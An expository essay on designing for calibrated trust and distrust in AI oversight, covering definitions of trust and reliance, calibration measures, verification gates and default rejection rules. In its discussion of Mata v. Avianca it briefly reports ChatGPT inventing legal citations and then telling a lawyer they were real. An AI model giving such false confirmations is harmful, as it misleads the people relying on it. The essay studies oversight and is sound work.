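# Designing for Calibrated Distrust of AI Systems Alongside Calibrated Trust

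## Trust, distrust and reliance: the basic terms

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people watch what AI systems do, check their output, and correct or stop them. Much of the research behind it is about trust. Psychologists and engineers have studied when operators rely on a machine, and how to get them to rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A smaller body of work is about distrust and whether oversight needs some of it, either in users' minds or in the procedures of the organisations that use AI. Researchers in both areas use the same few terms, but not always with the same meanings.

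Suppose a programmer works all day with a coding assistant, an AI system that writes and edits software on request. It drafts most of her code, and she accepts many of its suggestions after a glance. But it cannot delete anything from the company's customer database until a colleague has read and approved the command, and she would not want that rule relaxed. Whether she trusts the assistant, distrusts it, or does both depends on whether the question is about her expectations of it, how she uses it, how good it actually is, or what the company's rules allow.

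Her mixed position is common. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In the 2025 survey, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily. 46% actively distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it, leaving about a fifth who did neither. Stack Overflow's own announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), put trust lower, at 29%. Many developers therefore work every day with tools they do not trust, unless the questions drew very different respondents.

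### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because the truster expects that party to do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Predictability is not enough for trust under this definition. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and employees keep bad news from him for that reason.

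Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, extended the idea to machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose by it. The agent may be a person or an automated system. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Lee and See define trust as the attitude, while Mayer and colleagues define it as something closer to the intention. The paper *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and joins them in a simple model, in which a person forms an intention to rely by weighing the attitude against the risk she perceives.

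For most questions about oversight, one definition can cover trust in both systems and people. Trust is the willingness to rely on a system or person, under risk and uncertainty, because one expects it to serve one's goals. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) defines trust in AI in nearly the same way.

Some philosophers would object that nobody can trust a machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, many of them hold that trust is reliance plus something more, which shows in how people react when trust fails. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed but not betrayed. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, report that the dispute is open for AI. One side regards trust in artefacts as a category mistake, and the other thinks that taking medical advice from an AI system involves more than relying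 on a boat to stay afloat. The working definition leaves this unsettled. It requires an expectation about results, but not goodwill on the machine's part.

Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, whereas trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence towards the trusting person, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. For machines, Lee and See replaced these with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People do not observe any of these directly. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. In its example, a user sees a chatbot write one excellent poem after another and concludes that it is highly competent. That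 conclusion may not hold for other work. Peters and Visser point out that some people will not trust even the most trustworthy model, and that people often trust an untrustworthy one.

### Reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. People can also rely without trusting. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee cooperates with a co-worker whom she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the co-worker for any harm to her interests. Her behaviour looks like trust, but she cooperates because she sees little risk.

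Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Lee and See, following earlier work on automation, call these misuse and disuse. In one of their examples of misuse, pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers, which lost the mills part of the benefit of automation.

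Over-reliance and under-reliance both compare what a person does with the correctness of a particular output, so the same person can do both with the same system on the same day. A programmer might accept a faulty function and later reject a sound one. Calibrated reliance, the aim of most research in this field, is reliance that matches how reliable the system is, ideally case by case. Treating reliance as all-or-nothing is a simplification, as Lee and See concede about their own account, because a programmer who keeps half of a draft and rewrites the rest has relied on it in part.

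### Distrust

The word "distrust" causes more confusion than "trust" does. Lee and See use it to mean only that a person's trust falls short of what the system can do, so someone who thinks fairly well of an excellent system would count as distrusting it. Other writers call this shortfall "undertrust", which is clearer because "distrust" ordinarily means something more definite.

Roy Lewicki, with McAllister and Bies, gave the stronger sense its standard definition in 1998. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, restate it, defining trust as "confident positive expectations regarding another's conduct" and distrust as "confident negative expectations" about that conduct. Both involve some certainty, whereas a person with low trust lacks hope and hesitates, unsure what the other will do. A person with high distrust is fearful, sceptical and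 vigilant, and thinks she knows what to watch for.

Distrust also differs from having no view. In *Trust and Distrust* (2020), D'Cruz calls trust and distrust contraries rather than contradictories, meaning that a person cannot both trust and distrust someone about the same matter but can do neither. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners, for example, because he has no evidence either way. A new user of an AI system is often in this position, and she may decline to rely on it only because she is waiting to see how well it performs. People also decline to rely on others for reasons unrelated to distrust. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone does not ask a colleague for help because she knows how busy the colleague is.

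One of D'Cruz's cases suggests that a negative expectation is still not quite enough for distrust. A financier buys insurance against loan defaults and will profit if the borrowers fail to pay. He believes they have committed to pay and expects them to break that commitment, yet it sounds odd to say he distrusts them, because their failure doesn't threaten him. D'Cruz tentatively suggests that distrust is a defensive stance. This fits a definition suited to oversight, in which distrust is an active expectation of harm or failure that leads one to hold back, watch or check.

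Like trust, distrust usually has a particular object. Lewicki and colleagues suggest that people who are asked whether they trust someone should reply "to do what?" They describe a spouse who trusts the other with the children but not with the sports car. The programmer could similarly trust the assistant to draft code but distrust it with the database. Scholars disagree about whether such a pair of attitudes is one thing or two. D'Cruz adds that distrust spreads beyond its original object more readily than trust does. A homeowner who doubts an electrician's skill with wiring may begin to wonder whether the man knows his own limits, and so come to doubt his plumbing too.

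People can have reasons to distrust an AI system other than technical faults. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that raises premiums or refuses cover based on a system's estimates of a person's risk of future illness. Even if independent agencies have certified the system on every count, the customer has a reason for distrust, because the insurer gains when the estimates run high. Calibrated distrust therefore means being wary of a system and checking it in proportion to the known or suspected ways it can fail or serve someone else's interests.

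### Rules and barriers

So far, distrust has meant a person's state of mind. A distrust structure is a standing rule, role or technical barrier that limits or checks a system regardless of how the people involved feel about it. The programmer's database rule is an example, since it would apply even to a new colleague with no opinion about the assistant, or on a day when she felt completely confident in it.

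*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) presents an AI system for systematic literature reviews (methodical surveys of the research on a question) that requires users to stop at checkpoints and verify its work. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without any additional check. This finding concerns attitudes, since no participant completed a full review. In a full review, the checkpoints would have required those 22 to verify the system's work, just like the other 41.

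Two kinds of distrust structure matter most for AI output. The names are working terms, not established ones, but the devices are old.

A default rejection zone is a class of outputs, actions or uses that an organisation refuses unless someone has met a stated condition for acceptance. For example, many organisations have their bank refuse any cheque above a certain sum unless it has a second signature. A cheque falls in the zone because of its sum alone, so the clerk who returns it need not suspect the first signatory.

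A verification gate is a check that an output or action must pass before it takes effect. An audit of a company's accounts before they are published is one example. The protection a gate gives depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs it stops.

A default rejection zone specifies what is rejected unless a condition is met, while a gate specifies an examination. The two often work together. In the programmer's company, deletion commands are rejected by default unless a colleague approves them, and that approval works as a gate if the colleague really reads the command. The company might also run automated tests on all new code before release. Those tests would be a gate without a zone, because nobody presumes that the code is bad.

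Attitude, behaviour, system and structure require different kinds of evidence, and studies that confuse them are easy to misread. For instance, Scharowski and colleagues warn that a study which records only reliance has not measured trust.

| Kind of thing | Terms | How to find out | In the programmer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Trust, distrust | Ask her, usually with a questionnaire | She expects usable code and fears a careless deletion |
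| Behaviour | Reliance, over-reliance, under-reliance | Observe her, for example by counting how often she switches to the system's answer | She accepts many suggestions after a glance |
| Property of the system | Trustworthiness | Test it, and look into how it works and whose purposes it serves | How often its code is in fact correct, among other things |
| Structure | Default rejection zone, verification gate | Read the rules and the software's permissions | The database refuses deletions that no colleague has approved |

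### Three positions and four questions

Writers on oversight who accept most of these distinctions still disagree about what to aim for. Some want to calibrate reliance, so that people use a system's output when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. On this view, distrust needs no separate place in the design. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) expresses the outlook behind this position, treating overtrust and undertrust as the two failures and calibrated trust as the productive middle ground. Peters and Visser, and later Paaßen and colleagues, want users to develop distrust alongside trust, so that they have reasons to hold back as well as to rely on a system. A third position is to build distrust into institutions, through rules, roles and barriers that work regardless of how users feel.

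They part on four questions:

- Are trust and distrust separable? On the one-scale view, distrust is the low end of a single scale of trust. On the two-scale view they are separate attitudes, each of which can be high or low towards the same object. Researchers have tried to decide between the views by statistical analysis of questionnaires.
- Does it help to make users distrustful, or do they simply reject more of everything, correct output included?
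- When does refusal by default pay, given that it also turns away output that would have been fine?
- Do verification gates catch the errors that they exist to catch?

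## The case for calibrated reliance as the single aim

Supporters of calibrated reliance think oversight needs no other aim, because accepting a wrong answer does harm and so does rejecting a right one. They therefore see neither more trust nor more distrust as good in itself. They treat distrust as part of calibration, since someone who accurately judges that a system is bad at a task will distrust it and either check the output or do the task another way.

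### From misuse and disuse to calibration

The idea grew out of research on industrial automation and early computer advice. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that studies in the 1980s found people followed advice from computer-based decision aids even when it was clearly wrong. Other researchers traced accidents, including a Baltimore train accident, partly to operators who put too little trust in their control systems. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) credit Muir (1987) with the idea that trust should exactly match what a system can do and how it actually performs.

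Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two errors misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation*, a decade after Muir. A designer has to look at both when judging a remedy, because a warning that halves misuse may do harm overall if it doubles disuse.

Lee and See drew the relationship as a graph, with the system's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two match. Trust above the line leads to misuse and trust below it to disuse. Because a person can be on the line on average and still rely on a system badly, they add two further measures:

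- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if a fall in a coding assistant's success rate from 99% to 60% moves the programmer's confidence only from 85% to 80%.
- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the programmer has separate opinions of the assistant's formatting and its database commands. With high temporal specificity, her opinion changes when the assistant's performance does.

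These refinements cover much of what a separate notion of distrust might be used to describe. In these terms, a programmer who accepts the assistant's drafts but fears its deletion commands has one attitude with high functional specificity. Operators seem capable of such specificity. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. D'Cruz's observation that distrust spreads easily may therefore apply less to machines than to electricians, although industrial controllers are much easier to tell apart than a chatbot's abilities.

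Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They recommend showing a system's past performance, revealing intermediate results and training operators in how reliable the system is in different situations. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to use it properly. But they don't always favour caution, and would give the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions.

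Lee and See's review also gives reasons to be wary of distrust as a goal. People rarely use a system they distrust, so they see little of how it performs and have little chance to revise their opinion. They also watch a trusted system less closely, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. Suspicious people do not necessarily monitor automation better. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

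More recent experiments with AI show both under-reliance and over-reliance. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that trust in AI is best seen as calibrated reliance "under informational and institutional constraints". Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found under-reliance when they tested AI in the screening of teachers in Ghana. Full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and reverted to their own idiosyncratic grading. Chevrier and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that people were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

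More information about a system does not reliably correct overreliance or underreliance. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2026) found that explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. Managers did delegate more to the algorithm after feedback on their own mistakes. They had overestimated their recruiting skill, and reliance depends on how people compare the system with themselves. Irlenbusch calls the survey selective and treats the experiments as evidence about mechanisms, so the survey shows that both errors occur but not which is more common.

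### Whether distrust needs a concept of its own

There is also a theoretical argument for a single aim. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited their model of trust in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust: Past, Present, and Future* (2007) and considered whether distrust is separate from trust. They had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. A person at the lowest level of trust will therefore take no risk with the other party, and it is hard to see what a distrustful person would do beyond that. If trust and distrust are opposites, measuring one also measures the other, so a second construct adds little.

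Their model can also explain the usual counterexamples, because it treats trust as domain-specific. A spouse who trusts their partner with the children but not with the sports car has high trust in one domain and low trust in another, so the case does not require trust and distrust about the same matter.

A harder case for the one-scale view is a new user with no opinion of a system, who may take as few risks with it as someone who firmly expects it to fail. A defender of the view can reply that the two users differ in certainty. The new user has a vague estimate of the system's reliability and will revise it quickly, while the distrustful user is confident in a low estimate. Certainty is a second quantity, but it applies to high estimates as much as to low ones.

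This argument depends on the premise that trust and distrust lie on a single scale. Other management scholars, among them Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, treat distrust as related to trust but distinct from it, and questionnaire data bear on who is right. Even if the two are distinct, calibrated reliance could remain the single aim, because it concerns behaviour, and a user with two separate attitudes still has to decide what to do with each output. The two-scale view would affect how designers influence that decision more than which decisions are good.

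### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, a researcher needs cases whose right answers she already knows. Suppose an AI system gives advice on 100 such cases and is right on 80. A user accepts its advice on 76 of those 80 cases and on 14 of the 20 it gets wrong.

She accepts 14 of the system's 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejects 4 of its 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 5%. If she corrects every wrong answer she rejects, and gets the case wrong whenever she rejects a right answer, 76 + 6 = 82 cases end up right. That is two more than the system would have got right alone.

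Mehrotra and colleagues quote one definition of appropriate trust from earlier work that is close to this score. It is the fraction of tasks in which people used the model's prediction when it was right and did not use it when it was wrong. The definition equates this fraction with the accuracy of people's final decisions, but the two can differ when there are more than two possible answers, because a person may reject one wrong answer and choose another. If the user corrects only three of the six errors she rejects, the pair scores 79, which is worse than the system alone, even though she accepts and rejects the same answers as before.

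She accepted 90 of the 100 answers. That figure says very little about her calibration, as a comparison with three other users who also accept 90 answers shows:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 80 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 90 |
| User in the example | 76 | 14 | 70% | 5% | 82 |
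| Typical result of accepting at random | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 74 |
| Worst possible | 70 | 20 | 100% | 12.5% | 70 |

If a system is right 80% of the time, a user does better to accept all its answers than to accept 80% of them at random. Out of 100 answers, the random 80 would typically include 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. The 20 she rejected would include only 4 wrong ones, so her joint score would be 68, compared with 80 for accepting everything. Rejecting answers helps only if most of the rejected ones are wrong. Irlenbusch likewise warns against inferring calibration from use or acceptance alone.

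The joint score also weights both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the user's 14 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections add up to 144 units of harm. Someone who refused every answer would lose 80 right ones, which is 80 units. Blanket refusal can therefore be the best policy under the single aim, without any appeal to distrust, when wrong answers do enough harm and people are bad enough at spotting them.

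### Checks in proportion to risk

On this view, verification gates are also a means of improving reliance, and an organisation should use them where the errors they prevent would do more harm than the delay. A supporter of calibration could therefore keep the rule that a colleague must approve every deletion from the customer database, because a wrong deletion is harmful even if it is rare.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) apply this reasoning to the interfaces of text-generating systems in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. They propose "calibrated friction", obstacles that increase with the epistemic risk of relying on an output, which is roughly the risk of acting on a claim without adequate grounds. When the evidence for an answer is strong and the stakes are low, the user can proceed with few interruptions. When the evidence is limited or conflicting, or the stakes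 are high, the interface marks doubtful claims, prompts the user to inspect the cited sources, or requires confirmation before she acts.

They add that friction is justified only when it is proportionate to a genuine epistemic risk, and they reject its use as a mere behavioural nudge. Too little friction lets people accept what they should verify, while too much is paternalistic and obstructs reliance that may be justified. Calibrated friction therefore differs from a standing rule, because an interface that met this condition would reduce friction as the evidence for an output improved.

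Friction also has to direct attention to the right evidence. Karnatak and colleagues discuss *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When others questioned the citations, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Because he had stopped to check but used the source of the error to do so, a prompt to think again might have produced the same result. A link to an authoritative legal database could have exposed the problem. For the same reason, they want systems to add friction based on the quality of the retrieved evidence or agreement among sources. They warn against using a model's own statements of confidence, which tend to be close to certain whether or not the answer is right.

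Their paper is conceptual and does not test the proposal. They cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that friction can reduce over-reliance. It is one of several experiments on whether making users stop and think helps.

### Objections and replies

Users rarely know how reliable a system is on the case in front of them, and this is probably the most serious difficulty for the position. Irlenbusch cites Diecidue, Guecioueur and Xia (2026), who found that people can fail to distinguish adequately between changes in how likely a machine's predictions are to be accurate. In Lee and See's terms, their resolution is poor. Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that people and AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to pass to the people. People struggled to choose because they could not tell which cases were hard for them.

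Software that estimates reliability on the user's behalf has a similar problem. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that monitors calibration during use. It scores the user's trust, mainly by whether she adopts the system's outputs, and separately scores the system's trustworthiness. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the chatbot displays a warning and sends the language model a prompt meant to narrow it. The builders ran fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks and logged 144 steps. The trustworthiness score turned out to start from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task. The thresholds were also meant to make the chatbot respond sooner in riskier settings, but they did not.

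Ding and colleagues attribute both faults to their decision to compare two single numbers, and recommend that the next version use the underlying evidence instead. That may help, but they also point out that such a system never observes trustworthiness directly. In their prototype, the score depended partly on a human observer's judgements. An apparent case of over-trust could therefore be a mistake in the estimate.

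Defenders can reply that an aim may be worth having even if people only come near it, and that partial information helps. In a study that Lee and See describe, pilots who knew a flight predictor was not fully reliable divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. An AI system can also provide information about individual cases by declining to answer in some of them.

Karnatak and colleagues report how users reacted to such refusals from AVA-AI, a system that answers policy questions from a fixed collection of reports. With about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40 to 70% of the time, and users concluded it was not very capable. After the collection grew to over 4,000 reports, refusals fell below 10%, and users began to see them as a sign that the evidence was missing. The system's answers presumably improved over the same period, which may also have contributed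 to the change.

These replies work where errors leave some trace that a person or a program can detect. Where a wrong answer looks just like a right one, users can know at most how reliable the system is over a whole class of outputs. A calibrated user can then do no better than accept, check or refuse the whole class, and that policy is hard to distinguish from a default rejection zone or a gate.

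Another objection is that researchers have not agreed on what calibration is. Mehrotra and colleagues began with 1,697 search results and selected 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. The papers used a range of terms, most often "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust", and some had several definitions. A paper could qualify without an explicit definition if it cited earlier work or described how it measured the concept.

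The same person's trust can be appropriate under one definition and not under another. A user might accept everything from a system that happens to be right every time. Her trust is appropriate if it is judged by the accuracy of her decisions. It is not warranted under a definition that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, which requires the system's trustworthiness to cause the trust, because she would have accepted wrong answers too. Karnatak and colleagues make a related criticism of behavioural measures, which do not show whether someone accepted a correct output after examining the evidence or because the interface encouraged her to defer.

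Better testing is part of the answer. A researcher can state which definition she uses, report both error rates, and include enough wrong answers to reveal who accepts answers out of habit. The looser definitions are harder to defend. Irlenbusch judges reliance against a system's safeguards and social consequences as well as its capabilities, and allows that people may have principled reasons to resist a system that works. This is reasonable, but if "calibrated" comes to mean "right, all things considered", nobody could oppose the aim and it would offer designers little guidance. The version with two error rates is more useful, though it doesn't account for whose interests a system serves.

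Reliability can also change with each update to the underlying model, and people adjust slowly. Lee and See describe a 1994 analysis by Lee and Moray in which a fault's effect on trust was largest immediately and then diminished. Lee and Moray's model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Another study Lee and See cite found that when a system started out unreliable, people trusted and used it less even after it improved.

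An update can also undo a user's calibration without changing the system's average performance. Suppose the user in the 100-case example caught the six errors because they were all in arithmetic, which she had learned to check. If a new model makes no arithmetic mistakes but invents citations instead, it may still be right in 80 of 100 cases. She would now accept all 20 wrong answers, and her over-reliance would rise from 70% to 100%.

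The natural reply is to calibrate again after every update. The organisation could rerun its tests, tell users where the new model fails, and require extra checks until it has enough results. An individual user can do little of this herself and may not even know that the model has changed, so the organisation would have to run the tests and impose the checks after every update, including the ones its users felt confident about.

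## The case for trusting and distrusting the same system at once

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities*, argued that a person can strongly trust and strongly distrust the same party at the same time. They were writing about colleagues and business partners. Psychologists later applied the idea to AI, and some conclude that a good user needs both attitudes.

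The idea began as an argument from examples. In a 2017 interview with Gillespie, in *Trust dynamics and repair*, Lewicki recalled that one reviewer thought the premise was wrong, and that no data existed to settle the matter. Many of the examples came from long relationships. Lewicki trusts his wife to look after their children but not to clean his office, because she might throw out a pile of paper that he regards as research in progress.

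### Four combinations

The 1998 definitions describe trust as confident positive expectations and distrust as confident negative expectations. Guo and colleagues explain that these expectations are about different things, since trust concerns what a person hopes for and distrust concerns what she fears. Her hopes of a colleague can be high or low, and so can her fears, which gives four combinations.

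Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, point out that "low" here means the absence of the relevant feelings, not a small amount of them. Someone with low distrust, for example, has no fear and does little monitoring.

Combinations of trust and distrust matter most in relationships with many facets. Two colleagues may write reports together, share a budget and compete for the same promotion. As they deal with each other more often and on more kinds of business, each finds more reasons to trust the other and more reasons not to, and one set of reasons need not cancel out the other.

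| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A farmer leaves vegetables on an unattended stand and relies on customers to pay. A programmer lets an assistant reformat her code and does not look at the result. | A journalist depends on a politician for information and verifies it before publication. Another uses a chatbot to search leaked documents and checks every quotation against the original. |
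| **Low trust** | Two people who have just met expect neither help nor harm from each other. Someone tries an unfamiliar translation app on a restaurant menu. | A tenant whose landlord has kept deposits before gets every promise in writing. A clerk who has to use a transcription tool that invents sentences compares each page with the recording. |

Relationships tend to start with low trust and low distrust, because neither party knows much about the other. But reputation can change the starting point, and most users of a well-known chatbot have probably heard something about it. People with low trust and high distrust avoid depending on the other party. If they can't, they spend time and money on controls, as the tenant and the clerk do.

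Lewicki and colleagues use a farm stand as an example of high trust with low distrust, but it doesn't fit neatly. The farmer locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a little produce, which they describe as appropriate measures of distrust. He may expect honesty from most customers and theft from a few. Or the bolt may let him stop thinking about theft, in which case it is a distrust structure and is little evidence of his state of mind.

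The case for oversight depends on combining high trust with high distrust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies thought this combination might be the most common one in complex working relationships. The table's first example comes from Mancini's 1993 field study of Italian journalists, who built trust with politicians because they needed information from them, but distrusted them enough to confirm it before publication. Peters and Visser describe people in this position as pursuing opportunities while continually monitoring the risks.

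The journalist's trust in the chatbot's searches saves her from reading thousands of pages herself and probably missing something, while her distrust of its quotations makes her less likely to print one it made up. A designer would need different means to change each attitude. Evidence that the chatbot finds nearly all the relevant documents would increase her trust without reducing her fear of false quotations, but a link from each quotation to its source page would address that fear. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that measures that rebuild trust may leave distrust in place, and vice versa.

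People can also trust and distrust the same party at once by dividing up the relationship. Lewicki and colleagues describe parties who develop the parts of a relationship where trust has grown and limit access to the parts where it hasn't. The programmer who accepts her assistant's drafts but keeps it away from the customer database is doing this. Only the journalist's case does much to challenge the one-scale view, because the journalist uses and checks the system for the same activity, while the programmer keeps hers out of one activity altogether.

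### What trust and distrust each do

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered a reason to think that distrust has a function of its own. He held that trust and distrust both reduce complexity. In his view, other people might act in more ways than anyone can prepare for, so a person must narrow the possibilities before she can act.

Suppose the owner of a small company hires a bookkeeper who might steal from her. If she trusts him, she acts as though he will not. If she distrusts him, she treats theft as likely and protects herself, perhaps by having someone else approve all payments. Either attitude lets her decide how to proceed. An owner who merely lacks trust is still undecided, because she has neither dismissed the possibility of theft nor guarded against it.

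Luhmann's account supports the claim that distrust is more than a lack of trust, because distrust involves a plan. It gives less support to the claim that people can hold both attitudes at once. Paaßen and colleagues report a classification that groups his approach with those in which trust and distrust are mutually exclusive opposites. The example shows why, since the owner cannot both dismiss the possibility of theft and prepare for it. But she can guard against theft while dismissing the possibility that the same person will make arithmetic mistakes.

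Distrust simplifies a situation only if it is fairly specific. A user who believes only that a chatbot "may be wrong" has nothing in particular to do, but if she believes that it invents citations, she can look them up and perhaps worry less about the grammar.

### Explanations and reasons for distrust

Peters and Visser applied the two-scale view to explainable AI, a field whose methods show users why a system produced a given output. Many researchers in the field assume that explanations increase trust. Kastner and colleagues summarised the experiments on this assumption and found that explanations raised trust in some studies and lowered it or made no difference in others.

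Peters and Visser think one cause may be that explanations sometimes reveal faults. Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and the explanation highlights the hospital's label in the corner of the image instead of the lungs. The explanation has worked well, but a doctor who sees it should trust the diagnosis less. A study that counts only increases in trust as success would count this as a failure.

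Peters and Visser base their argument for distrust on the two errors of reliance, which are rejecting correct output and accepting wrong output. More trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, so they reject less correct output. Less trust only makes them less willing to rely, so they accept less wrong output but also less correct output. To avoid over-reliance, people need to be able to identify reasons against relying on a particular output. Peters and Visser say that Mayer and colleagues' model of trust doesn't provide this ability, because it defines trust as a willingness that holds whether or not the person can monitor the other party. They therefore propose adding a "healthy amount" of distrust, which would make users critical of a system's outputs without turning them against the system.

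Peters and Visser still aim for appropriate reliance, so they disagree with supporters of calibration only about how to achieve it. A supporter could reply that a user whose trust has good resolution, in Lee and See's sense, already relies less on doubtful outputs. Peters and Visser would presumably answer that people acquire such trust by looking for reasons not to rely on the system.

They also conclude that a trust score alone cannot distinguish an informed user, who has looked for errors, from a credulous one, who hasn't. Suppose a feature that marks a chatbot's doubtful sentences works, and users notice more of the chatbot's mistakes. Their trust might fall because they have seen the mistakes, stay the same because the feature affected only their wariness, or even rise because they can now check the answers and feel surer of what remains.

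A common way of scoring trust questionnaires can hide the difference between users who both trust and distrust a system and users who do neither. According to Peters and Visser, the most frequently used questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 items, five of which are about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest. On a simplified version with equal numbers of trust and distrust items, a user who answers 6 out of 7 to everything reports high trust and high distrust, and one who answers 2 to everything reports little of either, but both average 4 after the distrust scores are reversed.

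A separate distrust score would distinguish these two users, but it would not always identify the credulous one. A user who had tested a system thoroughly and found nothing wrong might report high trust and low distrust, and so might someone who had never tested it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give both some wrong answers and count how many each accepted.

Peters and Visser support their proposal with laboratory studies in which distrust improved people's thinking. Posten and Gino found that people made to feel distrustful had better memory, and in one study that trusting people accepted more misinformation. Schul and colleagues, whose work Paaßen and colleagues discuss, found that distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual environments, where routine strategies are less useful. These studies were not about AI. Mayo, reviewing this research, calls the distrustful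 mindset a "double-edged sword" because it also leads people to disbelieve correct information. This general suspicion differs from the selective wariness that Peters and Visser want, and experiments with users are needed to find out whether designers can produce that wariness without the suspicion.

### When the system works and distrust is still right

Peters and Visser want users to be wary because AI systems make mistakes. Paaßen and colleagues use a similar term, "healthy distrust", but theirs can be justified even when a system makes no mistakes that matter. They define it as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. It includes the intuition that something about this use is not right.

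The paper's main example is the health insurer with the certified risk score. The customer has reason for distrust because the insurer gains from high estimates. Two other possible grounds are that she cannot see how the system reaches its estimates and that perhaps no machine should make decisions with such high stakes.

Suppose the insurer scores 10,000 customers, and the system overestimates the risk of 500 of them and underestimates the risk of another 500 by the same amount. An auditor who compared average estimates with average outcomes would find no bias. But underestimates cost the insurer money, so its staff investigate low scores and correct 400 of the errors, while nobody investigates high scores. The insurer now overcharges 500 people and undercharges 100, although the system itself still performs as the auditor certified.

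Paaßen and colleagues think the incentive justifies distrust even if the company does not overcharge anyone. This seems right if distrust means wanting to see the figures, but less clearly so if it means believing that one has been overcharged, since an incentive is only weak evidence of that. The other two grounds do not depend on errors. Disclosure would address the objection to secrecy, but no amount of testing would satisfy a customer who objects to a machine making the decision. Even an accurate score can harm her if it leads the insurer to deny her cover.

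The example does not show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Major single-scale models of trust already include motives, which Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and Lee and See call purpose. A defender of the one-scale view could say that the customer has high trust in the accuracy of the score and low trust in the insurer. But the example does expose a limit of calibrated reliance as an aim. Only the insurer accepts or rejects the system's output, so the customer has no over-reliance to correct.

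Paaßen and colleagues describe her situation using Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A risk is possible damage that results from one's own decision, while a danger comes from outside. In their example, once umbrellas are easy to get, anyone who leaves home without one runs the risk of getting wet, whereas before umbrellas existed, rain was a danger. Similarly, the insurer takes a risk when it decides to use the scoring system, and the customer is exposed to a danger.

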